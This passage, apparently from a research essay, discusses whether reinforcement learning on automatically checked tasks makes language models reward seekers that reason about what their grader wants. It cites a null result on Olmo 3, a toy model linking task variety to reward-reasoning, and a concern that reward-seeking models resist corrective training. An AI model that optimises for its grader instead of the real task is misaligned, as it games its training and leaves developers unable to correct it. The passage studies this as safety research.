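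The effect did not appear in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), which repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Olmo's training may have been too short, too narrow or different in some other way, and a single attempt can't show which. But the result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind will make a model follow its grader.

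Models may differ partly because some were trained on more varied tasks than others. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied tasks favour reasoning about reward. If a developer spreads a fixed amount of practice evenly over a hundred kinds of task instead of one, a habit that helps with only one kind gets a hundredth of the practice, while reasoning about what the grader wants can still improve on every task.

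In the toy model, the boundary between training that produces reward-seeking and training that doesn't is close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. Multiplying the variety of tasks by a fixed factor, not necessarily ten, can therefore offset each tenfold drop in how often a model reasons about reward at the start. It is still a hypothesis that more varied training encourages reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for testing such arguments, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common.

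When a model learns a bad habit, developers usually add training tasks on which the habit fails. For example, adding a few large inputs should correct a programming model that handles only small ones. If the hypothesis is right, this remedy will work less well on a model that correctly predicts its grader, because the model will do well on the new tasks too. The extra variety may even make it rely on those predictions more. Adding tasks would help only where the model is wrong about what the grader will reward, and the more it can observe about the grader, the fewer such tasks there will be.
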